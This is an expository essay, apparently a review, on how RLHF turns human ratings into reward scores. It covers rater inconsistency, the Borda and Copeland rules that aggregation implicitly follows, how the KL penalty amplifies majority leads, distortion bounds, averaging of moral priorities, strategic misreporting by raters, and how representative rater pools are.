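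The table is weak evidence about moral questions. Only four of the 44 cases were ethical or political, and all 25 non-attitudes concerned small talk or facts. This is partly because the researchers mainly used the non-attitude label when they could not think of a preference someone might plausibly hold. They also examined only inconsistent cases, so the 57% they classed as non-attitudes does not estimate how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The few moral cases suggest that people have views on contested answers, but that their scores depend on which considerations come to mind.

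Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out the less consistent raters in PluriHarms flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. For this analysis, they measured inconsistency differently, by grouping prompts into themes, such as self-harm, and comparing how much each person's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. But the scores of a rater who rates a mild question about self-harm low and a dangerous one high will also vary within the theme, so some of the raters this measure counts as inconsistent may be the most discerning.

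The 18.6% figure is hard to trace. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority verdict, with 50 as the threshold for harmful. The appendix lists 17 flipped prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, and 11 with the less consistent half. Seventeen of the 150 prompts is 11%, but the two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% may combine both comparisons.

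The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so dropping the other half would raise the overall average by about 6.5 points. This suggests that the two groups differ in more than random error. Age, education, politics and other recorded traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so a developer could not use them to screen out inconsistent raters in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered ratings, and they call it an open question whether filtering would produce a better one.

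### A changed mind or a slip

Ghafouri and colleagues had to find repeats in data that other people had collected for other purposes. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) planned the repeats in their study, *Moral Change or Noise?*. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life the transplant would add, and whether they had committed violent crimes.

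Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of three to five sessions, spread over up to two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients and facts in a new order each time. The researchers analysed the 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

On average, people departed from their own usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Someone who tossed a coin at each of six showings would do so about 34% of the time. The participants therefore had real but not perfectly stable preferences. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less consistent when some facts favoured one patient and some the other.

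Carelessness doesn't seem to explain all of this. People who took more of the facts into account changed their answers more often, and people who took longer to decide changed theirs slightly more often. Some participants relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have grown tired or worked out what mattered to them, and their choices would look the same either way.

The same problem would arise with assisted dying. A rater who picks the balanced answer in March and the supportive one in April may have thought harder about the question, watched a relative die, or rushed through the second batch. A developer who knew the reason would follow the later verdict if the rater had reflected, but keep the earlier one if the rater had rushed. Keswani and colleagues consider this a fundamental limitation of learning from choices alone, and they call for data on people's reasons.

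Instability also made people harder to predict. The researchers grouped participants by how steady their answers were and how steadily they seemed to weigh the facts. Models fitted to each person separately had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for participants unsteady on both counts than for those steady on both. The difference was 5 points in a single model fitted to everyone's choices. Predictions for the least steady group also tended to get worse as more time passed after training.

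The participants were members of the public making hypothetical choices over a few days, and doctors might choose more consistently. Real changes in moral outlook may also take much longer than two weeks.

### When several answers will do

Two different answers to a question can both be acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence, which can be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. For the study, Malaysians from several ethnic groups judged AI answers to questions about local life, including religion, language and work. Participants marked each of three answers as acceptable or not and wrote a short reason. They could accept all three or none.

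The final data covered 20 people and 107 prompts, with three raters for each prompt. In 225 of 321 judgements (70%), the rater accepted more than one answer. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers each won the approval of two or more raters, an agreement that would have been hidden if raters had been made to choose a single answer.

The researchers then simulated a rule that keeps only the most widely accepted answer to each prompt. The answer in position A won on 57 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14. Yet a majority of raters had accepted A on 79 prompts, B on 80 and C on 73. Some of A's apparent lead may come from how the researchers broke ties, since 44 prompts had no single most accepted answer.

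In one example, a user asked about expressing solidarity with Gaza at work. All three raters accepted an answer that gave pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against the user's career. The rule kept the first answer and discarded the second, although raters gave sensible reasons for the second in their written comments.

Without those comments, we couldn't tell from the 79% figure whether raters had considered the answers they accepted or were just lenient. They accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted the same share at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. Chua and colleagues found that people who accepted more answers agreed with the majority about as often as stricter raters did, but with 20 participants that test could easily miss a difference.

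RLHF also discards less than the simulated rule, because a tuned model can still produce an answer that scores slightly below the best one. But the score does not show whether a lower-ranked answer is unacceptable or just somewhat less popular. If training strongly favours high scores, the model may almost stop giving a balanced answer on assisted dying that nearly everyone would accept.

### What more ratings can repair

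Defenders of current practice can reply that individual ratings don't need to be reliable, because errors cancel out in a large sample. This is correct for random errors. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the balanced answer on assisted dying, and every rater mistakenly clicks the answer they don't prefer one time in ten. The balanced answer will then receive about 58% of the choices (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), so a large sample will still identify the answer most raters prefer, though it will slightly understate the margin.

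Rating errors don't cancel out when they favor the same kind of answer. Suppose raters choose between a balanced answer and a longer, supportive one. If 30% of them have no opinion and pick the longer answer, and the rest prefer the balanced answer 60 to 40, the balanced answer gets 42% of all choices and loses. Collecting a million more ratings from the same kinds of people would only make the 42% estimate more precise.

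Disagreement can also be systematic without being an error. In PluriHarms, people who had experienced more online toxicity gave higher harm scores. Li and colleagues found that raters' traits explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% when they allowed the traits to interact. That share is small, but a larger sample from the same population would not remove it.

More sophisticated reward models can help by estimating a separate error rate for each rater or allowing for the difficulty of each item. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such methods exist but argue that the four types of response still need different treatment. For example, the raters who always choose the longer answer would make the same choice if they saw the item again, so a model that estimates reliability from repeated items would classify them as reliable. To find them, the developer would have to vary the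 length of the answers.

The strongest defence of ratings is that many judgements of quality are stable. If only one of two summaries contains an invented quotation, raters who notice it will probably prefer the accurate summary both today and next week. Ghafouri and colleagues agree, and do not want to abandon RLHF. They also accept that a wavering preference can be useful. Someone who picks the balanced answer in 75% of settings has a weak preference for it, and a developer can reasonably train on that.

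The right kind of additional data can therefore recover some of what is lost. More raters reduce random error. Asking the same rater again reveals doubt that a single choice hides, but not the reason for it. Varied comparisons can recover some of the reasons and conditions behind a rater's choices. Keswani and colleagues could estimate how heavily each person weighed the eight facts about kidney patients because they had chosen those facts and varied them systematically. An answer about assisted dying has no such short list of features, and a rater may care about one that the developer never thought to vary.

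Collecting more comparisons won't show whether an answer is acceptable, or how much the choice matters to one rater compared with another. To learn either, the developer has to ask a different question.

### Asking for more than a choice

A scale can record how strongly raters feel, but people use scales differently. One rater's 80 may express the same enthusiasm as another's 60. A fine scale can also record a lot of meaningless detail, as with the greeting that one person scored 10, 50 and 100. The format can even reverse a result. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people sometimes choose one option over another but score the rejected one higher. For greetings and other routine exchanges, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking only whether the answer is acceptable.

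Giving raters a way to express doubt is simpler. Survey researchers have found that answers shift dramatically when people can say "I don't know". PluriHarms included an "Unsure" option beside its 100-point scale, according to *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026). Ghafouri and colleagues suggest tracking how often raters use such an option, since frequent use may mean the item or the instructions are unclear. An "Unsure" option would also let a developer distinguish raters who are undecided about assisted dying from those who narrowly prefer one answer.

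Written reasons capture much more than ratings, but they take more work. In the texts that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed, 49% of people asked for truthfulness, but they meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert consensus, and others wanted facts even when they were unpopular. Raters with these views could all reward the answer on assisted dying that they considered truthful, yet choose different answers.

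Someone then has to interpret the texts. Two people who independently sorted a sample by the values expressed agreed only moderately, at 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model agreed with a human coder about as well, at 0.55 on the same sample. The texts averaged 40 words, so they probably show what came to mind first rather than anyone's full views. *From Weights to Words* (2026) proposes a way to use written feedback in training. A language model drafts possible reasons for choosing each answer, and the method turns these into a few dimensions for comparing answers and modeling each person's preferences.

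Asking people for reasons can also change their judgements. In interviews about kidney allocation, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) found that some participants changed their minds about whether a fact was relevant while explaining their choices. Two did so over whether a patient's dependents should count. Others said they needed more information, which might change their first judgement. A developer may welcome such changes when seeking people's considered views, but not when trying to measure the opinions they already held.

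A rating in several parts is a compromise between a click and an essay. Raters could judge separately whether the answer on assisted dying describes the law correctly, treats both sides fairly and responds kindly to a man whose mother is dying. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend splitting broad criteria this way, much as Coyne does, but did not test the idea. Raters succeeded in spotting sycophancy when asked about it directly, which suggests that specific questions can help. But training may merge the parts again. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that this happened with InstructGPT.

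Checking raters for consistency is comparatively cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of the items in a project with 10,000 ratings would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Rewording some items would also reveal raters whose answers depend on the phrasing. Neither check would detect raters who interpret "helpful" differently from one another if each applies the same interpretation throughout.

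Richer ratings improve a model only if training uses the extra detail, and often it does not. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), some developers ask raters how strongly they prefer one answer over another, on a five- or eight-point scale, but then train the reward model only on which answer they preferred.

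## How many ratings become one score

The developer has to combine all the ratings into a single score for each answer. If raters compare only two answers, and 60 prefer one while 40 prefer the other, the majority's choice scores higher. But when they compare three or more, the standard method can put an answer first even though most raters prefer a different one.

Suppose the model can give three answers to the man who asks whether the law should let doctors help his mother die. Answer A supports a legal right to assisted dying, B sets out the arguments on both sides, and C opposes the right. Of 100 raters, 60 support the right and rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40 want a chatbot to stay neutral but would rather it oppose the right than support it, so they rank the answers B, C, A.

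### Why the compromise can win

An answer's Borda score is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over the other answers. It is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the underlying voting rule in the 18th century.

| Answer | Raters who prefer it to A | Raters who prefer it to B | Raters who prefer it to C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (supports the right) | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
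| B (both sides) | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C (opposes the right) | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

Most raters prefer A to B, and most prefer A to C. B still has the highest Borda score, because everyone prefers it to C.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to the choices of raters who disagree ranks outputs by their Borda scores. Such a model would therefore rank B first. The mathematics is older than RLHF, and Halpern and colleagues trace parts of it to Ernst Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) points out that developers can apply a voting rule in this way even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

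The theorem has three main assumptions. The developer has enough comparisons to know exactly what share of raters prefers each output in each pair. Raters compare every pair equally often. And the reward model can give any output whatever score fits best without changing the scores of the others.

The proof starts from the best fit, where each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, which is its Borda score. The two must be equal because raising an answer's score raises its predicted win rate against every other answer. If the predicted average were too low, raising the score would improve the fit, and if it were too high, lowering the score would. Now suppose B has a higher score than A. The model then predicts that B does better than A against every other answer and beats A more than half the time. B's predicted average is therefore higher than A's, and so is its Borda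 score.

In the assisted dying case, the best-fitting scores put B 0.31 points above A, and A 1.24 points above C. With these scores, the model predicts that 42% of raters prefer A to B and 78% prefer A to C. The true figure is 60% for both comparisons. The two predictions average 60%, as the proof requires, but the model wrongly predicts that most raters prefer B to A.

Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda rule tends to select broadly acceptable answers and mark down polarising ones. Some people would welcome this, but critics of the rule reply that it gives bland answers a systematic advantage over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

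The compromise doesn't always win. If the 40 opponents had ranked the answers C, B, A, the exact reverse of the supporters' order, the Borda scores would have been 0.6 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.4 for C. Whenever two groups have exactly opposite rankings, the Borda order matches the larger group's, however many answers they compare. The rule can help a minority that partly agrees with the majority, but it helps much less when the two groups want opposite things.

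Siththaranjan and colleagues also constructed a case where the Borda winner is hard to defend. Suppose 60% of people value output A at 10 and the other 40% value it at 0. Output B is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the other 10%, some of whom value A at 0. Output C is worth 2 to everyone. Most people prefer A to each alternative, and A has the highest average value, at 6 compared with 2.8 for B and 2 for C. But B has a higher Borda score than A, 0.65 to 0.60, so standard training ranks B first. The best remaining argument for B is that everyone gets some value from it.

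Real training departs from the theorem's assumptions. In an election, every voter can usually rank every candidate. Dai and Fleisig (2024) stress in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that in training, each rater sees only a few outputs, only a few raters see each output, and the reward model must then score outputs that nobody has rated. It has to base its scores on features that outputs share, so it can't adjust each output's score independently.

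That restriction can break even the most basic guarantee of a voting rule. If every rater prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer always has the higher Borda score. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model limited to a weighted sum of fixed features can rank the two in the opposite order. The same weights have to fit all the comparisons, and the weights that fit best overall may get the unanimous pair wrong. The Borda theorem therefore describes the ranking the standard method would produce without such constraints.

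The theorem doesn't depend on why ratings conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rating but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the criterion they applied. They used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of crowdworkers' choices, to test the effect of mixed criteria. Half of the labels recorded which answer was more helpful and half recorded which was less harmful, but the reward model's input didn't include the criterion. The researchers then gave the model 187 pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful in each pair, to prompts designed to trick chatbots into misbehaving.

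A reward model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher in 52% of pairs. One trained only on harmlessness did so in 4%, and one trained on a mixture of the two did so in 25%. In the original data, the type of prompt largely revealed the criterion. The researchers removed that clue by having GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite criterion, which made the mixture harder than the original data.

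### How the other answers change the result

If raters never see answer C, A beats B by 60 to 40. If they also compare C with the others, B wins, even though nobody ranks C first and a tuned model would hardly ever write it.

The winner also depends on how often C appears. Halpern and colleagues state the theorem for a model that writes some answers more often than others, so comparisons with common answers count for more. In the assisted dying case, B wins only if C makes up more than a fifth of the answers. If the model writes one version of B, one of C and four of A that differ only in wording, C's share is a sixth and A wins, although no rater has changed their mind.

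Near-duplicates like these are normal. Halpern and colleagues note that a language model's answers tend to cluster around a few ideas, each expressed in many ways, so the number of versions reflects how the answers were sampled as much as anyone's preferences. Developers can easily merge exact copies, but to discount paraphrases they have to decide when two answers are similar enough to count as one, and a single added sentence can change the moral message of an answer on assisted dying.

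*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) raises a related concern about Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between AI models. Its leaderboard uses the same fitting method, and the site shows new and highly ranked models more often than others. The choice of models to compare could therefore affect the ranking, but the paper does not measure this effect.

Sometimes no single ranking agrees with every majority preference. Suppose raters fall into three groups of equal size. The first ranks the answers A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If raters compare every pair equally often, all three Borda scores are 0.5, and the reward model gives the answers equal scores. Training then leaves the model giving each answer as often as it did before, so its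 pretraining still determines those frequencies.

### How training enlarges a lead

How far the tuned model moves towards the top-scoring answer depends on the KL penalty. If λ is the penalty's weight, the ideal solution is:

odds of A over B after training = starting odds × e^((r(A) − r(B))/λ)

If raters compare only two answers, the formula raises the raters' odds to the power 1/λ. In the earlier example, the 60 to 40 split gives odds of 1.5 to 1. With λ = 0.1, these become about 58 to 1, or 98%. The table shows other splits, again for a model that starts with no preference.

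| Raters who prefer A | Tuned model gives A, λ = 1 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 55% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 99% | more than 99.9% |

Even when the reward model accurately represents a 55 to 45 split, the tuned model can give the larger group's answer seven times as often as the smaller group's. This is the clearest way the mathematics favours majorities.

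Small changes in the ranking become large changes in behaviour for the same reason. Suppose the starting odds are equal and λ = 0.1. If the comparisons include all three answers on assisted dying, the tuned model gives B, the balanced answer, about 95% of the time. If the developer leaves out C, the same opinions from the same 100 people produce a model that gives A, which supports a legal right, about 98% of the time.

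A tuned model can still favor the answer that most raters liked less if the untuned model strongly favored it. If the untuned model wrote B a hundred times as often as A, a 60 to 40 lead for A among raters, with λ = 0.1, would raise A to only 37% of answers. All these figures assume that training reaches the ideal solution, which real training may not do. They also treat A and B as the only possible answers, while a real model can spread its output over many versions of each.

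### When a majority vote comes first

So far, each rater's choice has gone into the reward model separately. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects instead take a majority vote on each comparison first, treating dissent as noise, and train only on the winner. With enough votes on each comparison, the reward model then follows a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. This version of RLHF does follow majority rule. In the assisted dying case, A now comes first because it beats both alternatives, while B beats only C.

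A few votes per comparison are not enough to guarantee this. If a developer draws three of the 100 raters at random, a majority of the three will prefer A to B about 65% of the time, compared with 60% for a single rater. B still has the higher Borda score, by 0.68 to 0.65. With five raters per comparison, A overtakes B by 0.68 to 0.66. The raters' opinions are the same in both cases, and the developer may have chosen the number of raters per comparison to fit a budget.

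A majority vote also removes the evidence that a question was contested. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examined this loss in HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. They disagreed on 49% of the posts in the training set. For 43% of the disputed posts in the test set, every rater considered the post at least offensive, but they split over whether it was hate speech.

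The researchers trained three classifiers from BERT, a small language model released in 2018. The first learned only the majority label. The second learned the share of raters who chose each label, such as two thirds for hate speech and one third for offensive. The third predicted the labels of 106 individual raters and averaged the predictions.

| Measure | Trained on majority labels | Trained on the split | Trained on individual raters |
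|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80% | 80% | 83% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 58% | 58% | 55% |
| Average confidence when wrong about posts split between hate speech and offensive | 71% | 65% | 50% |

Some drop in accuracy on disputed posts is expected, because a prediction counted as accurate only if it matched the majority label. A classifier that matched the one dissenting rater was marked wrong. The drop therefore doesn't show that the classifiers learned the wrong values, though it does show that preserving the split, or modelling raters individually, didn't help them predict the majority label.

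The confidence figures matter more for RLHF. On posts that split the raters, the classifier trained only on majority labels was the most confident when it was wrong. The last classifier's low confidence may come partly from averaging 106 predictions, which tends to even them out. But the classifier trained on the split, which used no such averaging, was also less confident than the one trained on majority labels.

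Muhumuza and colleagues also checked whether raters had misread the posts, using the words each rater had highlighted to justify their label. In 73% of the pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, the highlighted words overlapped substantially, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. This suggests that they noticed the same language but judged it differently. With three raters per post and no information about their backgrounds, the researchers could not rule out carelessness or say whether the dissenters belonged to any particular group. They did not test a reward model, and they present the extension to RLHF as a hypothesis.

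### Slight and strong preferences

The Borda rule and the Copeland rule ignore how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, US government aid for low-income students. Poorer students may need that information to learn that they can afford college.

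Suppose answer A leaves the grant out and answer B includes it. Sixty students value A at 0.55 and B at 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, because B is slightly longer. The other 40 value A at 0 and B at 1. If everyone picks the answer they value more, A wins 60 to 40. But A's average value is 0.33 (0.6 × 0.55), while B's is 0.67 (0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 1). Training on these picks with a light KL penalty would make the chatbot leave out the grant almost every time.

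Siththaranjan and colleagues give a simple proof that no method using only the same choices can reliably solve this. Suppose everyone values A at 0, while half of people value B at 3 and half at −1. B's average value is 1, so B is better on average. Now suppose the two halves value B at 1 and −3. B's average value is then −1, so B is worse on average, but every person makes the same choice as before. A method that uses only the choices must give the same answer in both cases, so it will get at least one of them wrong.

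The method does better when disagreement resembles random noise. If how much people value an answer varies randomly around the average, and varies in the same way for every answer, the Bradley–Terry ranking matches the ranking by average value. Choices between two summaries of a news article may come close to this. The grant case doesn't, because the large differences from the average all involve the same answer and the same kind of student.

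It is also debatable whether strong preferences should count for more. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A zealot might value an answer that insults a religious minority at 1 and every alternative at 0, and an average would give that preference its full weight. Averaging also makes sense only if one person's 0.55 can be compared with another's, a strong assumption given how differently people use rating scales.

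Real raters are less consistent than the students in this example, and their inconsistency can help the share of choices partly reflect how strong their preferences are. Someone who slightly prefers A will sometimes pick B, while someone who strongly prefers A rarely will. In the grant case, if the 40 students who prefer B always pick it, B wins when the 60 who slightly prefer A pick it less than five times in six.

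The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues gives some support to this idea, since its participants wavered least when nearly all the facts favoured one patient. But people also waver when they're tired or confused, so developers can't rely on inconsistency to show what matters most to raters.

Gölz and colleagues worked out how much such noise can help. In their model, every rater has private values between 0 and 1 and makes choices according to a personal Bradley–Terry formula:

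P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(A) − u(B))))

Here u(A) is the value of A to that rater, and β determines how strongly choices depend on differences in value. People choose almost at random when β is low and nearly always pick the answer they value more when it is very high, even when the difference is small.

The researchers then measured distortion, which they define as the highest average value of any possible answer divided by the average value of the answer the method chooses. A distortion of 1 is perfect. They proved that if each rater makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), even with unlimited raters. They also proved that the distortion of the Borda rule, which RLHF follows when there is no KL penalty, never exceeds the square of that number. The table shows these bounds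 and what would happen in the grant case at each level of noise.

| β | How often a student with a slight preference for A picks it | Share of all choices that go to A | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit on distortion for the Borda rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 42% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 62% | 38% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 73% | 44% | 5 | 25 |
| 20 | 88% | 53% | 10 | 100 |

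B wins in the first three rows, even though most students slightly prefer A. A wins in the last row, with a distortion of about 2 (0.67 divided by 0.33). That is far below the limit of 100 because the bounds describe the worst possible case, not the loss in a typical project.

The worst cases involve a small group with a great deal at stake. With β = 10, suppose that just under 5% of raters value one answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while everyone else values that answer at 0 and the others at 0.01. Raters then split 50 to 50 on every comparison, because the minority's strong preference balances the majority's weak one. The first answer is worth about five times as much on average, but the choices don't distinguish it from the others. A rater can't be more than 100% likely to pick an answer, so beyond a certain point a stronger preference has almost no effect on the choices.

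For large β, the Borda rule's worst-case distortion is at least about β, roughly twice the unavoidable minimum. Gölz and colleagues show that a different training method, which works directly with pairwise preferences, achieves the minimum. If the tuned model must also stay close to the starting model, the distortion of standard RLHF can in principle grow exponentially with β.

In their example, raters mostly compare answers A and B with a third answer, C, that the starting model almost never writes. The scores of A and B then mainly reflect how each does against C. The tuned model has to stay close to the starting model, so it can't switch to C and has to choose between A and B, which raters have seldom compared directly. It can end up giving B, which a tiny minority loves, even though A would be worth far more on average.

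This example needs a large mismatch between the answers that raters compare and those that the model usually writes. Developers who collect ratings on the starting model's own output would largely avoid it. For that case, Gölz and colleagues give a milder lower bound of about β but leave open how bad RLHF can be.

### Averaging people's moral priorities

A developer can estimate each person's priorities and then average them, instead of pooling everyone's choices. In 2018, Noothigattu and colleagues did this with data from the Moral Machine, an online study in which millions of people around the world judged dilemmas about self-driving cars. For example, a car might have to either hit a barrier and kill several young passengers or swerve into two elderly pedestrians. The researchers estimated how much weight each participant gave to features of the victims, then used the average weights to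 decide new cases.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, asked how often a minority would get its way under this method. They studied a simplified population of two groups, with everyone in each group agreeing, rather than reanalysing the Moral Machine answers. They represented each group's priorities as an arrow, or vector, and used the angle between the two arrows to measure how much the groups disagree. At 90 degrees the groups disagree on half of all dilemmas, and at 150 degrees on five sixths.

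Suppose the minority makes up 30% of the population and the angle between the two arrows is 90 degrees. The average arrow combines 70% of the majority's arrow with 30% of the minority's, and it points about 23 degrees away from the majority's. The minority therefore prevails in 23/90 of disputes, or about 26%. At 150 degrees the two arrows partly cancel out, so the average points only about 19 degrees away from the majority's and the minority prevails in 19/150 of disputes, or about 13%. The table gives results for groups of other sizes, using the same formula.

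| Minority's share of the population | Disputes it wins at 30 degrees | At 90 degrees | At 150 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 7% | 2% |
| 30% | 30% | 26% | 13% |
| 40% | 40% | 37% | 26% |

When the groups nearly agree, they have few disputes, and the minority wins these in proportion to its size. As their views diverge, there are more disputes and the minority wins a smaller proportion of them. This is majority bias in the sense that the larger group's influence exceeds its share of the population.

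Whether averaging is unfair to a minority depends on the alternative. If people voted on each dilemma separately, a 30% minority that disagreed with everyone else would lose every dispute, so averaging gives the minority more influence than majority rule would. Feffer and colleagues use a different standard, that a group's influence should be proportional to its size. Picking one person at random and letting their priorities decide everything would meet that standard on average, but they note that many people find it unacceptable to leave such decisions to chance.

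The result also applies to a simple reward model that scores each outcome by a weighted sum of the same features. If the developer fits this model to everyone's pooled choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, its weights point in the same direction as the average arrow in the population that Feffer and colleagues describe. This happens because the fit matches the average difference in features between chosen and rejected outcomes. For each group, that difference points along the group's own arrow, so pooling the choices has the same effect as averaging the arrows. The percentages won't be exactly the same in practice, because a large neural network can learn more complicated patterns and real groups contain people who disagree with one another.

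### Raters who misreport their preferences

All of these examples assume that raters answer honestly, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda rule can reward dishonest ratings. In the assisted dying case, the 60 supporters of a legal right like answer A best, the balanced answer B second and the opposing answer C least. B wins if they rate honestly. If more than 20 of them claimed to prefer C to B, B's Borda score would fall below 0.6 and A would win.

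Averaging moral priorities has the same weakness, which here favours the larger group. Feffer and colleagues prove that whatever the minority reports, the majority can find a report that makes the average match its own true priorities exactly. With a 30% minority at 90 degrees to the majority, the majority only has to tilt its reported arrow about 25 degrees from its true direction, away from the minority's. The average then matches the majority's true priorities, and the minority's share of disputes falls from 26% to zero.

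The minority can exaggerate too, but the majority still wins every dispute whenever the outcome is stable, meaning that neither group could gain by changing its report. For a 30% minority, a stable outcome exists as long as the angle is below about 155 degrees. Above that, each group always has a reason to change its report in response to the other. Feffer and colleagues argue that members of a group wouldn't need to coordinate, but they would need to know the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average.

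Raters in a typical RLHF project know much less. They judge a few of a practically unlimited number of outputs, and they can't easily tell how one dishonest choice will affect the score the reward model later gives another output. Dai and Fleisig therefore consider strategic voting less pressing in RLHF than in elections. A contractor who misreports also risks failing an agreement test like the one OpenAI used to select raters for InstructGPT. An organised group of ordinary users would face no such test when clicking thumbs up or down, and on a question like assisted dying it would know which answers to mark down.

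## Whether aggregated approval shows mainstream norms

A mainstream norm is a rule of conduct that most members of a society accept and expect one another to follow. Even if every rater answers honestly and the developer chooses a sensible aggregation rule, inferring such a norm from a high score assumes that the ratings show what the raters accept, that the raters resemble the society, and that whatever most people privately accept is the society's norm.

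Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he can answer messages during dinner at his in-laws' house. Answer A says a quick reply is fine. Answer B says he should leave the phone in his pocket and step outside if something is urgent. If most raters choose B, a developer may conclude that the raters' society has a norm against phones at the table.

### What raters accept when they pick an answer

A rating doesn't record the rater's reason, so a vote for B may reveal little about what the rater thinks of phones at the table. The rater may find B clearer, or think it the safer advice for a nervous guest.

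*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports how people scored their own conversations with AI models. Longer answers scored higher, while refusals and phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" scored lower. Such features of presentation explained only 6% of the variation in scores. The rest could come from the content, the rater or chance.

Raters also can't choose an answer that nobody shows them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. One community may want the chatbot to draw on the user's faith, while another wants a secular reply. If the model writes only secular replies, raters from both communities will pick one of those, and the data won't show that some of them wanted a reply that drew on faith.

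The researchers, most of them at Meta, measured how often this happens. They sorted answers along two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey, a long-running study of values around the world. One dimension runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise individual autonomy.

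When models wrote four answers to an everyday prompt, as they usually do for raters to compare, the four included an answer expressing traditional values 15% of the time on average, and one expressing survival values 30% of the time. Asking models for four answers with diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether models could learn a value from such data. For each prompt in PRISM, an AI judge chose the answer closest to one value, such as tradition, and the researchers tuned models on those choices. When the judge chose among ordinary answers, the tuned models expressed that value more than the original model did in about half of comparisons, close to chance. With deliberately varied answers, the tuned models did so in around 70% to 90%. PRISM's own answers came from 21 models, but even these were too alike for the training to work.

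### How rater pools differ from the public

When suitable answers are available, the majority in the rater pool may still be a minority in the country. Suppose half of a country's adults are over 45, and 70% of them object to phones at the table, compared with 40% of younger adults. Overall, 55% of adults object. But if only a tenth of the raters are over 45, 43% of the raters will object, and answer A will win.

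The developer can correct for age by giving older raters more weight, but only if the pool contains some. Almost none of the contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT were over 65, as Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) note in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* Weighting also can't correct for differences that the developer didn't record. People who do online tasks for money may differ from neighbours of the same age and education in ways that no census covers.

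Kirk and colleagues built PRISM partly to find out how much the choice of raters matters. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English speakers through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. For the UK and the US, they matched samples to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere they ran 33 country studies and tried to give each region a similar share of participants. Participants chose their own topics but were asked to hold some conversations about their values and some about issues that divide their community. They received no guidelines on what makes an answer good. The pool still had too many White, Western and educated people to represent the world.

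The ranking of the 21 models depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. Rankings also varied widely between random samples of 100 people, so some of these shifts may be due to chance.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. In the US sample, groups of 100 men tended to choose models that suited the whole sample less well than those chosen by representative groups of the same size. Compared with representative groups, groups of 100 white people appeared to choose models that were better for the sample as a whole but worse for people who weren't white.

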